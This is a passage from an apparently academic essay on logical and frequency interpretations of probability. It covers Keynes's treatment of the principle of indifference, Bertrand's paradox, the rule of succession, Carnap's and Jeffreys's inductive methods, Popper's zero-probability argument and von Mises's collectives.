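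We could instead treat every ratio of colours as equally probable, so that there is a 1/3 probability each that both cards are black, that one is, and that neither is. The card we turn over is certain to be black in the first case and has an even chance of being black in the second. The probability of turning up a black card is therefore 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. If we do turn one up, the probability that both cards are black is (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3.

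Most people would say 1/2 for the cards, yet the textbooks of Keynes's day used equal ratios for an urn of unknown contents. The choice can greatly change a prediction. Imagine an urn of ten balls, each black or white, from which we draw nine without putting them back, and all nine are black. If each of the 1,024 possible arrangements was equally probable at the start, the two that remain are also equally probable. One has a black tenth ball and the other a white one, so the probability that the tenth ball is black is still 1/2. It stays at 1/2 after any sequence of draws, because half of the remaining arrangements have a black ball next. If instead each of the 11 possible ratios was equally probable at the start, the probability that the tenth ball is black rises to 10/11, a result that also follows from Laplace's rule of succession.

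Putting the balls back makes little difference. After one black draw from ten balls, the arrangement assumption raises the probability of black on the next draw to 0.55, but only because we might pick the same ball again, since we have learned nothing about the other nine.

### Keynes's repair

Keynes argued that before we can say we have "no reason to prefer" one alternative to another, we have to judge which parts of the evidence are relevant. When we draw from an urn, for example, we assume that a ball's colour makes no difference to its chance of being drawn. We would not assume this if the black balls were iron, the white ones were tin, and we were drawing with a magnet. The principle applies only when any relevant evidence about one alternative is matched by corresponding evidence about the others.

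He also added that the principle doesn't apply to a pair of alternatives if we know that either can be split into two mutually exclusive alternatives that are both possible and have the same form as the original pair. The condition about form is essential, since we can split any proposition somehow. "The die shows a six" divides into "the die shows a six and it is raining in Paris" and "the die shows a six and it isn't raining in Paris", but neither of these has the form "the die shows face x", so the restriction doesn't exclude the six faces.

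Peden restates the repaired principle as six conditions on a set of n hypotheses. Each must be possible on the evidence, at most one can be true, and all must share a logical form. They can't be analysed into a different set that meets those conditions, their terms must be meaningful, and the evidence must not favour any of them. If one of them must be true, each then has probability 1/n.

"Not red" fails because it covers black, blue and many other colours. The principle therefore no longer assigns a probability to "this book is red", which seems right.

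"He lives in the British Isles" fails too, because it splits into Great Britain and Ireland. Keynes allowed that if we define "country" so that no country contains two others, a man may be equally likely to live in any of them. But the probability then depends on how we define "country". The British Isles get 2/3 if we count Great Britain, Ireland and France, and 4/5 if we count England, Scotland, Wales, Ireland and France. Keynes also seems to have changed his mind within the chapter. When he introduced the example, he called it implausible that the number of named parts was relevant evidence about where a man lives, but in defending the repair he wrote that a difference in the number of sub-alternatives is a relevant fact that we must take into account.

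For the cards and the urn, the repair treats arrangements, rather than ratios, as equally probable. In an urn of four balls, half the balls can be black in six ways, but a quarter can be black in only four, so our evidence about the two ratios isn't symmetrical. This is consistent, but Keynes wanted a logic that would justify learning from experience, and if all arrangements are equally probable, nine black balls are no evidence about the colour of the tenth. To justify induction, he had to add a separate assumption, that the variety in nature is limited.

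The repair gives no probability for specific volume, because any range of values contains smaller ranges. It gives no single probability for the chord either. Keynes thought that a chord with no width gives us nothing to count, so we have to treat it as the limit of a thin area. This area is a narrow triangle in the first solution and a strip with parallel sides in the second. He concluded that the three solutions are for different problems.

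For a point on a line, Keynes suggested dividing the line into m equal segments and treating the segments as the alternatives. Psillos and Stergiou object that nothing determines m, and that letting it grow without limit brings back the continuous case he was trying to avoid. A bigger difficulty is that whether segments are equal depends on the quantity being measured. Equal intervals of specific volume correspond to unequal intervals of density, and Keynes admitted that specific volume has no definite units for this purpose.

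Churchill and Williams (2026) show in *A Discretization of Bertrand's Paradox* that making the number of alternatives finite doesn't settle the chord problem. They put evenly spaced points on the circle, list every chord that joins two of them, and give each chord equal probability. With 100 points there are 4,950 chords, of which 1,650 are long, exactly 1/3. They also build a list from evenly spaced midpoints along evenly spaced radii. With 100 radii and 100 midpoints on each, half of the 10,000 chords are long. Both lists are finite and each chord is an indivisible alternative, so Keynes's principle can be applied to either list, but it doesn't determine which one to use.

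Keynes's repair therefore removes the contradictions mostly by leaving the problem cases without an answer. That is reasonable given his view that many probabilities have no numerical value, but it offers little help to anyone who wants a prior for a continuous quantity.

### Probability spread evenly over the logarithm

A more ambitious reply is to look for a distribution that comes out the same whichever scale we start from. For volume and density there is one. Instead of giving equal probability to equal intervals of volume, give it to equal intervals of the logarithm of volume. The probability that the volume lies below 2 is then

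ln 2 / ln 3 ≈ 0.63.

Starting from density, we want the probability that it lies between 1/2 and 1, when it must lie between 1/3 and 1:

(ln 1 − ln 1/2) / (ln 1 − ln 1/3) = ln 2 / ln 3 ≈ 0.63.

The answers agree because the logarithm of the density is minus the logarithm of the volume, so equal steps in one are equal steps in the other. Changing the units or squaring the volume makes no difference either, since the first only adds a constant to the logarithm and the second only doubles it.

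Other changes of variable do affect the answer. Suppose we pour a kilogram of the liquid into a tank that already holds one litre, and describe the liquid by the total volume in the tank. This is the specific volume plus 1, so it lies between 2 and 4, and we are asking whether it is below 3. Spreading probability evenly over the logarithm of the total gives ln(3/2)/ln 2, or about 0.58. Specific volume may be the more natural quantity, but choosing it for that reason requires knowledge about liquids and tanks, which the principle was supposed to work without.

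No probability distribution stays the same under every change of scale. *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox* (Sassoli de Bianchi, 2026) gives a short proof using the interval from 0 to 2. If the probabilities stay the same whenever we cut the interval into equal pieces and shuffle them, then equal lengths must have equal probability. If we then squeeze the half from 0 to 1 into the space from 0 to 1/2, and stretch the other half to fill the rest, the segment from 0 to 1/2 has probability 1/2. But it is only a quarter of the interval, so under the equal-length rule its probability should be 1/4. To treat alternatives even-handedly, we therefore need to know which of them are the same size, and we can't derive that from even-handedness itself.

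### Jaynes's solution for the chord

The American physicist Edwin Jaynes tried to get round this by taking the sizes from the statement of the problem. In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), he accepted that our intuitions about which events are equally possible are unreliable, but thought that we can safely be indifferent between problems. If two people face problems that are the same in every respect the wording mentions, they should assign the same probabilities. Bertrand did not specify the circle's size or position, or which way the observer faces, so the solution, if there is one, can't depend on them.

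Jaynes imagined throwing long straws at a circle on the floor. The direction the observer faces does not affect a chord's length, so the useful restrictions come from the circle's size and position.

A straw that crosses both the circle and a smaller one with the same centre makes a chord on each, and the two chords have the same midpoint. If the problem looks the same at either size, the probability that the midpoint lies within a distance r of the centre of a circle of radius R must have the form (r/R)^q, for some positive number q. A chord is long when its midpoint is within R/2 of the centre, so the probability of a long chord is (1/2)^q. This form rules out the method of random endpoints, which gives 1/3. If straws followed that method on one circle, about 48% of their chords on a concentric circle of half the radius would be long.

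If the circle's position shifts slightly, the same straw makes a chord with a different midpoint. Jaynes showed that the probabilities for the two positions match only if q is 1. This rules out the random midpoint, for which q is 2, and leaves 1/2 as the only answer.

Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, then stood over a five-inch circle and tossed broom straws at it. The chord lengths from 128 successful tosses fitted the prediction closely. Jaynes knew that pure thought can't guarantee such a result, and that a precise enough machine could produce any distribution. But he argued that any other distribution would have to vary from one circle to the next, which would take more skill than a person tossing straws has.

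Henri Poincaré had made a related argument about a wheel with many narrow compartments, alternately black and white. If the probabilities of the stopping points change smoothly around the wheel, black and white are nearly equally probable, whatever the exact probabilities are. Keynes objected that assuming smoothness amounts to assuming that each black compartment has a white neighbour of almost the same probability. The same criticism applies to Jaynes, whose prediction is good but relies on facts about how imprecisely people throw.

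### The critics

In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, the philosopher Nicholas Shackel distinguishes two strategies for resolving the paradox. One is to split Bertrand's question into several questions, each with its own answer. The other, which Jaynes tried, is to show that it is a single well-posed question. Shackel objects that Jaynes changed the problem by choosing a particular physical procedure.

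*Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (Drory, 2015) made this objection mathematical by deriving the other two answers from the same symmetries. Suppose we throw darts instead of straws, and for each dart that lands inside the circle, we draw the chord whose midpoint is at that spot. If we shift the circle, the dart stays where it is and the chord changes, whereas Jaynes's straw stayed where it was and the midpoint changed. The shift now leaves the probabilities unchanged only if the darts are spread evenly over the area, so q is 2 and the probability of a long chord is 1/4.

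Drory used a spinner to get 1/3. Someone stands at the centre, spins a needle, and walks in the direction it indicates until reaching the circle. A second spin there gives the direction of the chord. The procedure involves only angles, so the result doesn't depend on the circle's size or on where it is placed before the start. Nobody specified which way the person was facing at either spin, so all pairs of angles must be equally probable.

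Drory's criticism seems to me decisive against the claim that symmetry alone fixes the answer, though not against the prediction about straws.

 Once we know that someone is tossing straws, Jaynes's answer is the right one to expect. Bertrand's question doesn't mention straws.

Jaynes also conceded that his method fails on von Mises's wine and water problem. We know that a mixture is at least half wine, and we want the probability that it is at least three-quarters wine. Spreading probability evenly over the proportion of wine gives 1/2, but spreading it evenly over the ratio of water to wine, which runs from 0 to 1, gives 1/3. We can't spread it evenly over the logarithm of the ratio, because the ratio can be arbitrarily close to 0, so its logarithm has no lower limit. Jaynes suspected that the problem leaves so much open that no solution could satisfy all the symmetries at once.

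### Work since 2020

Several recent proposals replace indifference with the principle of maximum entropy, a rule for choosing the most spread-out distribution that fits what we know. Shackel (2020), in *Bertrand's paradox and the maximum entropy principle*, argues that the rule does no better on Bertrand's chord problem and creates a new paradox. Chechile, in *Bertrand's Paradox Resolution and Its Implications for the Bing–Fisher Problem*, claims a resolution that depends on identifying the "primary variate" to which the rule applies, but choosing between distance, angle and area was the original difficulty. For wine and water, Parker and Jeynes (2023), in *A Maximum Entropy Resolution to the Wine/Water Paradox*, combine maximum entropy with Benford's law, a regularity in the leading digits of many collections of numbers, so their solution also uses information that the original problem didn't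 contain.

Other writers expect less of the principle. Gyenis and Rédei (2015), in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, interpreted the paradox as a proof that relabelling the outcomes can change which probabilities count as uniform. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) treats indifference as a way to narrow down the possible distributions, not necessarily to a single one. For the chord, it requires only that rotating the circle makes no difference, which allows a long chord to have any probability from 0 to 1. For example, the probability is 0.9 if we choose a direction at random and then place the chord a quarter of a radius from the centre 90% of the time and three-quarters of a radius away otherwise. In a 2024 book, Shackel defends the principle but uses a more general principle to restrict the cases it covers, an approach similar to Keynes's.

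Sassoli de Bianchi's paper is a reply to that book. In 2014 he and Diederik Aerts divided Bertrand's question into an "easy" problem, deciding what physical object someone is throwing, and a "hard" one, averaging over all the ways to throw it. They got 1/2 for a stick, 1/3 for two pebbles on the circumference and 1/4 for one pebble inside the circle. Shackel objected that there are many ways to take such an average and that they give different results. Sassoli de Bianchi proves that every way that treats regions of equal size alike gives the same result, but concedes that the sizes have to come from the physical description. He considers it largely a matter of taste whether this solves the paradox or shows that Bertrand's question was incomplete.

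A Keynesian can accept this result by adding the physical description to the evidence h, so that the chord has a different probability relative to each description. But the Keynesian then gives up on deriving numerical probabilities from ignorance. If all we know about a liquid is that its specific volume lies between 1 and 3, we have no good reason to choose 1/2, 0.63 or 3/4 as the probability that it lies below 2.

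## Statistical inference with logical probabilities

In the last part of his *Treatise*, which is about statistics, Keynes tried to work out how much we can learn about a probability from an observed frequency. He divided statistics into description, which summarises collected data, and induction, which extends the summary to unobserved cases. Suppose a statistician finds a curve that closely fits the recorded ages at death of some group. The curve describes the group, but to get from it the probability that someone outside the group will die at 60, the statistician also has to know how the group's members came to be recorded and how they differ from other people. Most of this knowledge isn't numerical. Keynes thought statisticians often slid from description to induction without noticing, partly because they used terms such as "correlation" and "probable error" for both.

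### From a frequency to a probability

Keynes did not believe there was any direct and simple way to turn an observed frequency into a probability. He traced the question to letters that James Bernoulli and Leibniz exchanged in 1703, and he sided with Leibniz. Bernoulli pointed out that we can't work out from first principles how likely a man of 20 is to outlive a man of 60. But he suggested that if we watched 1,500 such pairs, and the younger man outlived the older in 1,000 of them, we could conclude that the younger man is twice as likely to be the survivor. Leibniz replied that nature's patterns hold only for the most part. New diseases might appear, however many deaths people had already recorded, and the problem needed an accurate account of all the circumstances more than a subtle calculation.

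Keynes took his main example of what goes wrong from Emanuel Czuber, an Austrian mathematician whom he considered unusually careful. Austria registered 4,311,076 male and 4,052,193 female births between 1866 and 1877. Given only that 6,533,961 boys were born from then until 1899, Czuber estimated the number of girls at 6,141,587, and calculated a probability of 0.9999779 that the true number lay within about 23,000 of this. Keynes objected that the prediction covered more births than the data did. The calculation also used only the counts, so it would have given the same near-certainty for counts of males called George and females called Mary. Czuber's confidence seemed sensible only because much other evidence shows that the sex ratio is stable, and he hadn't included that evidence in the argument. The births of 1895 to 1905 later fell outside limits that the same method had made practically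 certain.

### The rule of succession

Laplace had a more ambitious method. If an event has happened on all n occasions so far, and we know nothing else about it, his rule of succession gives a probability of (n+1)/(n+2) that it will happen next time. To derive this, let x be the event's unknown chance of happening on any one occasion, and treat every value of x from 0 to 1 as equally probable at the start. The probability of n successes in a row is xⁿ, so Bayes's theorem weights each value of x by xⁿ. The probability of another success is the weighted average of x:

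∫xⁿ⁺¹dx / ∫xⁿdx = (n+1)/(n+2), with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

Laplace used 5,000 years of sunrises to calculate odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. Under the same assumptions, the probability that it would rise every day for the next 5,000 years is only about one half.

Keynes found the results for small numbers of trials incredible. An event that nobody has tried to produce gets a probability of 1/2, and one that failed on its only trial still gets 1/3. We can easily think of four mutually exclusive events that each failed on their only trial, and their probabilities would add up to 4/3.

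Keynes also thought that the rule contradicts itself, because it begins by supposing that the event's probability is unknown and ends by giving it the value 1/2 before any trials. Psillos and Stergiou treat this as his main criticism, but it isn't a good one, because the 1/2 is just the average of the values that x might have. Keynes also objected that the proof multiplies x by itself as if the trials were independent, although one success raises the probability of the next to 2/3. But x² is the probability of two successes for a given x. When x is unknown, we have to average x², which gives 1/3, the same as multiplying 1/2 by 2/3. Robert (2010), in *Reading Keynes' Treatise on Probability*, finds the same mistake in other chapters, where Keynes confuses a fixed but unknown chance with the current estimate of it. Keynes's interpretation of probability probably encouraged this, because if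 every probability is relative to evidence, it is hard to see what a fixed, unknown one could be.

Keynes had a stronger case against the assumption that all values of x are equally probable. The English statistician Karl Pearson had defended it from experience, claiming that the frequencies we meet don't cluster around any particular value. Keynes answered that they plainly do. If we want to know what proportion of a population has red hair, or has a certain disease, or is called Jones, it is preposterous to suppose that the answer is as likely to be above 50% as below it. Keynes called Pearson's use of the rule "so foolish a theorem that to entertain it is discreditable". The assumption also can't hold for every characteristic at once. Suppose two unrelated characteristics each have a frequency that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The proportion of people with both is the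 product of the two frequencies, and the probability that it is below 1/4 is about 0.6, not the 0.25 that the assumption requires.

### Why repeated instances need a prior

For a law with no exceptions, such as "all swans are white", Keynes worked out exactly what repetition can do. Let p₀ be the probability of the law before we see any instances, and let qₙ be the probability of getting n favourable instances if the law is false. If the law is true, the instances are certain to be favourable, so Bayes's theorem gives the law a probability, after n of them, of

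pₙ = p₀ / (p₀ + qₙ(1 − p₀)).

Suppose that p₀ is 1/1,000, and that if the law is false, each new instance still has a probability of 0.9 of being favourable, whatever came before. After 50 favourable instances the law's probability is about 0.16, and after 100 it is about 0.97. But if p₀ is zero, pₙ is zero too, however many instances we collect, so repetition can raise the law's probability only if something else has already made it greater than zero.

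The formula also requires qₙ to shrink. If we look only at English swans, and the law is false because of black swans in Australia, every new English swan will still be white, so counting more of them achieves very little. Keynes thought this was why scientists care more about the variety of their instances than the number. The predictions of the *Nautical Almanac* confirm Newton's theory thousands of times a day, but we are impressed by how much the circumstances differ.

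The argument also applies to mathematics. Fermat's formula 2^(2^a) + 1 gives a prime number when a is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and people once took this as some reason to believe that it always does. (When a is 5, the result is divisible by 641.) Keynes thought this was reasonable only if the claim that the formula always gives a prime had some probability before anyone checked it.

### Limited independent variety

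To supply the positive prior, Keynes assumed that nature's variety is limited. He supposed that an object's observable properties arise from a small number of underlying "generator" properties. Properties produced by the same generator, or by the same combination of generators, form a group that always occurs together. If the number of generators is finite, so is the number of groups. When we find whiteness along with the other features of a swan, the probability that they belong to the same group is then above zero. If the number of independent groups were unlimited, that probability might be zero.

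This isn't quite enough for a universal law, because different generators might produce the same feature. One cause might make a bird both look like a swan and be white, while another makes a bird look like a swan without making it white. Keynes could find no good grounds for ruling this out. He suggested that perhaps we should conclude only that any given swan is probably white, rather than that it is probable that all swans are white.

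Keynes thought that the hypothesis of limited variety needs only some positive initial probability, not certainty. The regularity we find in the world can then raise that probability, by the same formula as before. To justify the initial probability, he proposed that we can see directly that objects of certain kinds have limited variety, much as we can see that mere position in time and space makes no difference to how things behave. He admitted that he had no fully adequate reason for accepting this. Psillos and Stergiou conclude that he ends up relying on past experience after all, and that supporting one inductive hypothesis with a more basic one threatens an infinite regress. That seems right. Keynes showed what induction has to assume, which is a real achievement, but he gave no independent reason to believe the assumption.

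### Lexis and the stability of frequencies

Most statistical generalisations have exceptions. For those that do, Keynes thought the total frequency in a body of data is worth very little by itself, since any collection of things must show some frequency or other. He thought we need to check whether the frequency stays the same when we divide the data in different ways.

He took the method from the German economist Wilhelm Lexis. Suppose a proportion p of all cases have some characteristic, and we divide the cases into groups of g. If every case had the same independent chance p of having the characteristic, the standard deviation of the groups' frequencies (the usual measure of their spread) would be about √(p(1−p)/g). Lexis divided the actual standard deviation by this figure and called the result Q. For example, if ten districts have 1,000 births each, and 51% of all the babies are boys,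 chance alone should produce a standard deviation of about 0.016 between districts. If the actual figure is 0.016, Q is 1, and nothing suggests that the district matters. If it is 0.04, Q is 2.5, and the districts probably differ in some way that affects the sex ratio.

The test is stricter for large groups. From 1859 to 1871, the ratio of boys to girls born in England's 45 registration districts varied about as much as we would expect by chance. The ratio for the whole country varied only between 1.035 and 1.047 from year to year, but Q was about 1.6, because with some 730,000 births a year the ratio should have varied even less.

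Q can also be below 1, which suggests that the cases depend on one another. The economist Francis Edgeworth counted dactyls (a long syllable followed by two short ones) in Virgil's *Aeneid* and found a spread of about 1.2, where random mixing would have given 1.38. Lexis and Edgeworth disagreed about what the figures meant, and Keynes thought both had misunderstood the principles of poetry, if not those of probability. He explained that a dactyl in one part of a line makes another in the same line less likely.

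On this view, even complete birth records for nineteenth-century England would not justify a prediction about the proportion of boys born in Cambridge next year. But if that proportion held steady when we grouped the births by season, locality, social class and the sex of earlier children, we would have an argument "worth something". The argument would still apply to a particular case only if we knew nothing else relevant about that case. The Post Office's figures may give the probability that a stranger will post a letter without an address, but Keynes wouldn't have used them to predict his own behaviour.

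Keynes therefore wanted statistical technique to be "strictly limited to preparing the numerical aspects of our material" for ordinary inductive reasoning. A correlation coefficient, for example, measures how closely two quantities go together in a set of observations. By luck, or by ordering the names conveniently, we might find a high correlation between babies' weights and their Christian names, but nobody would infer a law from it. Keynes thought sensible investigators used correlations only to check conclusions they had reached on other grounds.

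### How statisticians and economists received it

Robert, a Bayesian statistician, considers Part V a scholarly survey of the past that contributed nothing to statistics. Keynes praised stability but never gave a procedure for deciding when a difference between groups is significant, although Pearson's chi-squared test had existed since 1900 and William Gosset's t test since 1908. He also did not make clear how to choose the groups. If we keep dividing, we eventually reach groups of one, whose frequencies can only be 0 or 1. Keynes also seems to have overlooked that results from dividing the same data in many ways are not independent. Robert further accuses him of an "ultra-conditioning fallacy": the more we take into account about each case, the less it resembles any other, until we have no frequencies left to study.

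These are fair criticisms of Keynes as a statistician. But Robert says he has no interest in the philosophical parts, and Keynes's warning about extending a result from the sampled cases to cases of another kind would still apply if Keynes had used the best tests available. Robert also notes that the method of groups resembles a modern hierarchical model, in which each group has its own chance of success and these chances vary around a common value.

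Keynes had more influence on economists in the United States. Warren Persons, a Harvard economist known for his work on business forecasting, drew on the *Treatise* in his 1923 presidential address to the American Statistical Association. He argued that probability theory was no basis for forecasting, because the successive figures in an economic series are neither independent nor drawn at random from a larger population. Many American economists between the wars took a similar view. They calculated averages and correlations but relied on their knowledge of the economy to decide how far to trust them.

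The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo did much to end this in 1944. He pointed out that the figures don't have to be independent, because we can treat the whole series as a single draw from a joint distribution and build the dependence between one year and the next into the model. This answers Persons's objection about independence, but it doesn't tell us whether the model will still hold next year, which was Leibniz's worry.

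### Carnap's formula

The German-born philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to give logical probability the exact rules that Keynes had thought impossible in most cases. In *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1952) he set out a whole family of rules for predicting the next case. Suppose that there are k kinds of thing, that we have examined s things, and that n of them were of the kind we are interested in. The probability that the next one is of that kind, in the notation that Peden uses, is

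(n + λ/k) / (s + λ).

λ (lambda) can be anything from zero upwards. We can think of it as a number of imaginary observations, spread equally over the k kinds, that we add to the real ones. If an urn contains only black and white balls, and we draw 10, putting each one back before the next draw, and 7 are white, then n is 7, s is 10 and k is 2.

| λ | Calculation | Probability that the next ball is white |
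|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 7/10 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 8/12 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 57/110 | 0.52 |
| Very large | approaches 1/2 | 0.50 |

A person who chooses a small λ relies almost entirely on the observed frequency, and will be nearly certain after a single white ball that the next is white. A very large λ keeps the probability close to 1/2 even after many draws. When λ is 2, the formula gives the same answer as the rule of succession.

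One natural use of indifference gives a very large λ, though that may look like a silly choice. Carnap defined a state description as a complete list of which things have which properties. Psillos and Stergiou show that equally probable state descriptions keep the answer at 1/2, just as equally probable arrangements did for Keynes's urn. In 1950 Carnap preferred a rule that first gives equal probability to each ratio of black to white, then divides that probability among the arrangements with that ratio. With two kinds of thing, this is again the rule of succession.

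We can't tell in advance which λ is correct, because a small λ works well in a very uniform world and badly in a mixed one, and we don't know which kind we live in. Carnap came to treat λ as the investigator's choice, which gives up much of what Keynes had meant by a logical relation. The formula also depends on how we classify things. If we count black, white and red as three possible kinds, and keep λ at 2, the probability of white falls from 0.67 to 0.64, even though we haven't drawn any red balls. Carnap at first required a language with a word for every basic property in the world. Psillos and Stergiou compare this requirement to Keynes's limited variety, and note that Carnap later dropped it.

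### Jeffreys's priors and tests

The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys turned logical probability into a method that scientists could use on measurements. Peden counts him among those who arrived at the logical view largely independently of Keynes. In *Theory of Probability* (1939), Jeffreys took probability to be the degree of belief that is reasonable on given evidence, but he insisted that it always has a numerical value. According to Robert, Jeffreys reviewed Keynes's book kindly in 1922 but later criticised Keynes for denying that all probabilities have numerical values.

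Jeffreys needed priors for unknown quantities about which a scientist knows very little. For a quantity that must be positive, such as the size of a measurement error, he spread the probability evenly over its logarithm, as one can for volume and density. In 1946 he proposed a more general rule that makes the prior proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, a measure of how well the planned experiment can distinguish nearby values of the parameter. Two people who use this rule will reach the same conclusions even if they describe the unknown on different scales, such as θ and θ².

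For ten draws from the urn, where θ is the chance of a white ball, the prior is proportional to 1/√(θ(1−θ)). If seven of the ten balls drawn are white, the probability that the next one is white is 7.5/11, or about 0.68, which is Carnap's formula with λ equal to 1. This prior avoids the contradictions of indifference because the scale comes from the experiment, not from how someone happens to describe the unknown. But this also makes the prior change with the experiment. If the experimenter had planned to stop at the seventh white ball, and this took ten draws, the probability would be 0.67. The difference is small, but a defender of logical probability should find it awkward, because an experimenter's plan for when to stop isn't evidence about what is in the urn.

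Testing an exact hypothesis, such as θ = 1/2, required a different kind of prior. If we spread probability smoothly over all the values of θ, the exact value 1/2 gets probability zero, and by Keynes's formula no data can raise it. Jeffreys therefore gave the exact value a probability of its own, usually 1/2, and spread the rest over the alternatives. He then compared the probability of the data if θ is exactly 1/2 with their average probability over the alternatives. The ratio of the two, now called a Bayes factor, is the amount by which we should multiply the odds on the exact hypothesis after seeing the data.

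In this kind of test, data can support the exact hypothesis rather than merely fail to refute it. An alternative that allows θ to be almost anything gives a low probability to any particular result, so data close to what the exact hypothesis predicts will support that hypothesis. The weakness of the test is that the Bayes factor depends on how widely we spread probability over the values of θ under the alternative, even when there is a lot of data.

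### Do laws have a probability of zero?

Popper thought inference with logical probabilities failed for the most important hypotheses in science. In an appendix to the 1959 edition of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he argued that every universal law has a logical probability of zero in an infinite universe. A law holds only if all its instances do. If each independent instance has a probability of 0.99, the probability that 1,000 of them all hold is about 0.00004, and it approaches zero as the number of instances grows. On Keynes's formula, no evidence could then make a law even slightly probable. Popper welcomed this conclusion because he held that science should look for bold theories that survive severe tests, not probable ones.

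Popper's argument assumes that the instances are independent. If they are, a million white swans are no evidence about the next one, so Popper had already assumed that we can't learn from experience. But dropping independence doesn't by itself give laws a probability above zero. With Carnap's formula, and λ and k both equal to 2, the instances do support one another, but the probability that the first N balls are all white is 1/(N+1), which also goes to zero as N grows, though more slowly. Carnap accepted this result. He thought that people who rely on a law, such as engineers, only need it to hold in the next few cases, which is close to what Keynes had suggested.

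Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch had published a better answer in 1921, long before Popper's appendix. They argued that the laws scientists consider are equations that someone could write down, so they can be put in a list, even an endless one. We can give the first law a prior of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. These priors add up to 1, and each is above zero. The twentieth law's prior is only about one in a million. But if each new favourable instance would have a probability of 0.9 if the law were false, 200 of them would raise the law's probability above 0.999.

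The laws on an infinite list can't all have the same positive probability, so some must be more probable than others. Wrinch and Jeffreys gave the simpler laws higher probabilities. Popper objected that simpler laws are less probable, not more. A circle is a special kind of ellipse, so the hypothesis that a planet moves in a circle can't be more probable than the hypothesis that it moves in an ellipse. This is true, but Jeffreys could reply that he was comparing the circle with ellipses that are not circles. Those hypotheses exclude each other, and the probability calculus allows either to be more probable.

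Popper therefore didn't show that logic forces the probability of a law to be zero, and Wrinch and Jeffreys didn't show that logic forces it to be positive. Wrinch and Jeffreys started from the fact that scientists do become confident in laws, and worked out what priors would make this reasonable. Someone who gives a law a prior probability of zero breaks no rule of the probability calculus, but no evidence will ever persuade them that the law is true.

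## Von Mises: probability as the limit of a frequency in a random sequence

Scientific laws have no probability in von Mises's theory, so the problem of finding a prior for them doesn't arise. In *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, a lecture published in 1941, von Mises held that the theory's only aim is to describe mass phenomena and repetitive events, such as games of chance or deaths in a large population. He considered it a science like geometry or mechanics, which starts from experience and then proceeds by mathematics.

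Von Mises refused to ask how probable it is that Napoleon was a real person rather than a solar myth. Napoleon's existence is an isolated fact, so there is no sequence of similar observations in which we could count how often such a claim turned out true. Von Mises didn't mind people calling such things probable in conversation. A precise definition of probability can exclude some everyday uses without being defective, just as the physicists' definition of energy doesn't cover everything people mean by the word.

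Von Mises explained the theory to a wider audience in *Probability, Statistics and Truth*, the English version of his 1928 book. Broad (1937), in *Critical Notices*, reviewed the second German edition and described which subjects von Mises thought the theory covered. Games of chance, insurance and certain problems in physics fall clearly within it, the credibility of witnesses is a borderline case, and the truth of a historical narrative falls outside it. Keynes had wanted his logic to cover all of these.

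Von Mises also rejected the principle of indifference. If we ask people where the centre of gravity of an unknown cube is, most will say that it is probably in the middle. In a passage that Yap quotes in *Why Read “Probability, Statistics and Truth” by Richard von Mises Now*, he replied that they rely on their knowledge of many other cubes, not on their ignorance of this one. He thought that we learn that a die is fair the same way we learn that it is loaded, from a long series of throws.

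### The two axioms

Von Mises based his theory on the collective, an infinite sequence of outcomes that idealises a long record of observations. The record might list the throws of a die, or it might mark each healthy 40-year-old man with a 1 if he lives to 41 and a 0 if he dies first. In such records, the relative frequency of each outcome varies only slightly once there are enough observations. Von Mises therefore assumed that each relative frequency has an exact limit in the collective.

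Let n(A) be the number of times that outcome A occurs among the first n members of the sequence. According to the first axiom, n(A)/n approaches a limit for every outcome A:

P(A) = lim n(A)/n, as n → ∞.

This limit counts as a probability only if the sequence is also random. Von Mises defined randomness using place selections. A place selection is a rule for keeping or discarding each member of the sequence based only on its position and the outcomes before it. Formally, it consists of a function sₙ(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ₋₁) for each n, which equals 1 if we keep the nth member and 0 if we discard it. The function doesn't include xₙ, so whether we keep a member can't depend on its own outcome.

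The second axiom requires that if a place selection S picks an infinite subsequence S(X) from the collective X, then every outcome has the same limiting frequency in S(X) as in X.

The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … satisfies the first axiom but fails the second. After an even number of terms, exactly half are ones. After an odd number n, the share of ones is 1/2 − 1/(2n), so the frequency converges to 1/2. But if we keep only the even-numbered terms, we get 1, 1, 1, …, in which the frequency of ones is 1. The original sequence is therefore not a collective, and von Mises would not call its limit of 1/2 a probability. The economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe quotes a similar example from the book, about a road with a large stone at every mile and a small one at every tenth of a mile. About a tenth of the stones are large, but anyone who has just passed a large one can predict that the next nine will be small.

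It follows that no formula can generate a collective. If a formula gave us every outcome, we could use it to select only the 1s. *Roots of Randomness*, a study of the history and mathematics of these axioms, traces this result to von Mises's own paper of 1919. Critics took it as evidence that collectives don't exist, but Abraham Wald and Arthur Copeland later proved that they do if we fix a countable list of place selections beforehand.

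Probabilities of 0 and 1 also have an unusual meaning here. An outcome has probability 0 if its relative frequency tends to zero, which can happen even if the outcome occurs infinitely often, as long as it becomes rare enough.

### Gambling systems

A place selection is like a gambler's rule for choosing which games to bet on. One gambler might bet only on prime-numbered tosses. Another might bet only after nine heads in a row. Von Mises gave the example of betting on a prime-numbered game only after a loss, and on any other game only after a win.

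If the gambler would win 60% of all the games, the second axiom implies that he would also win 60% of his bets in the long run by following any one of these rules. Von Mises called this axiom the principle of the excluded gambling system. He took it from experience, as he did the first axiom. Broad explains that the evidence for stable frequencies comes from casinos and state lotteries, and the evidence for randomness from the failure of every gambling system. According to *Roots of Randomness*, von Mises compared the second axiom to the conservation of energy, which rules out perpetual-motion machines.

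### The four operations

Von Mises thought the probability calculus could only derive new probabilities from ones we already have. We start with collectives whose distributions (the limiting frequencies of all their outcomes) are known, form new collectives from them, and calculate the new distributions. He thought every problem in probability theory has this form, and that four operations are enough to solve them all.

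The first, selection, means applying a place selection. By the second axiom, this gives a collective with the same distribution.

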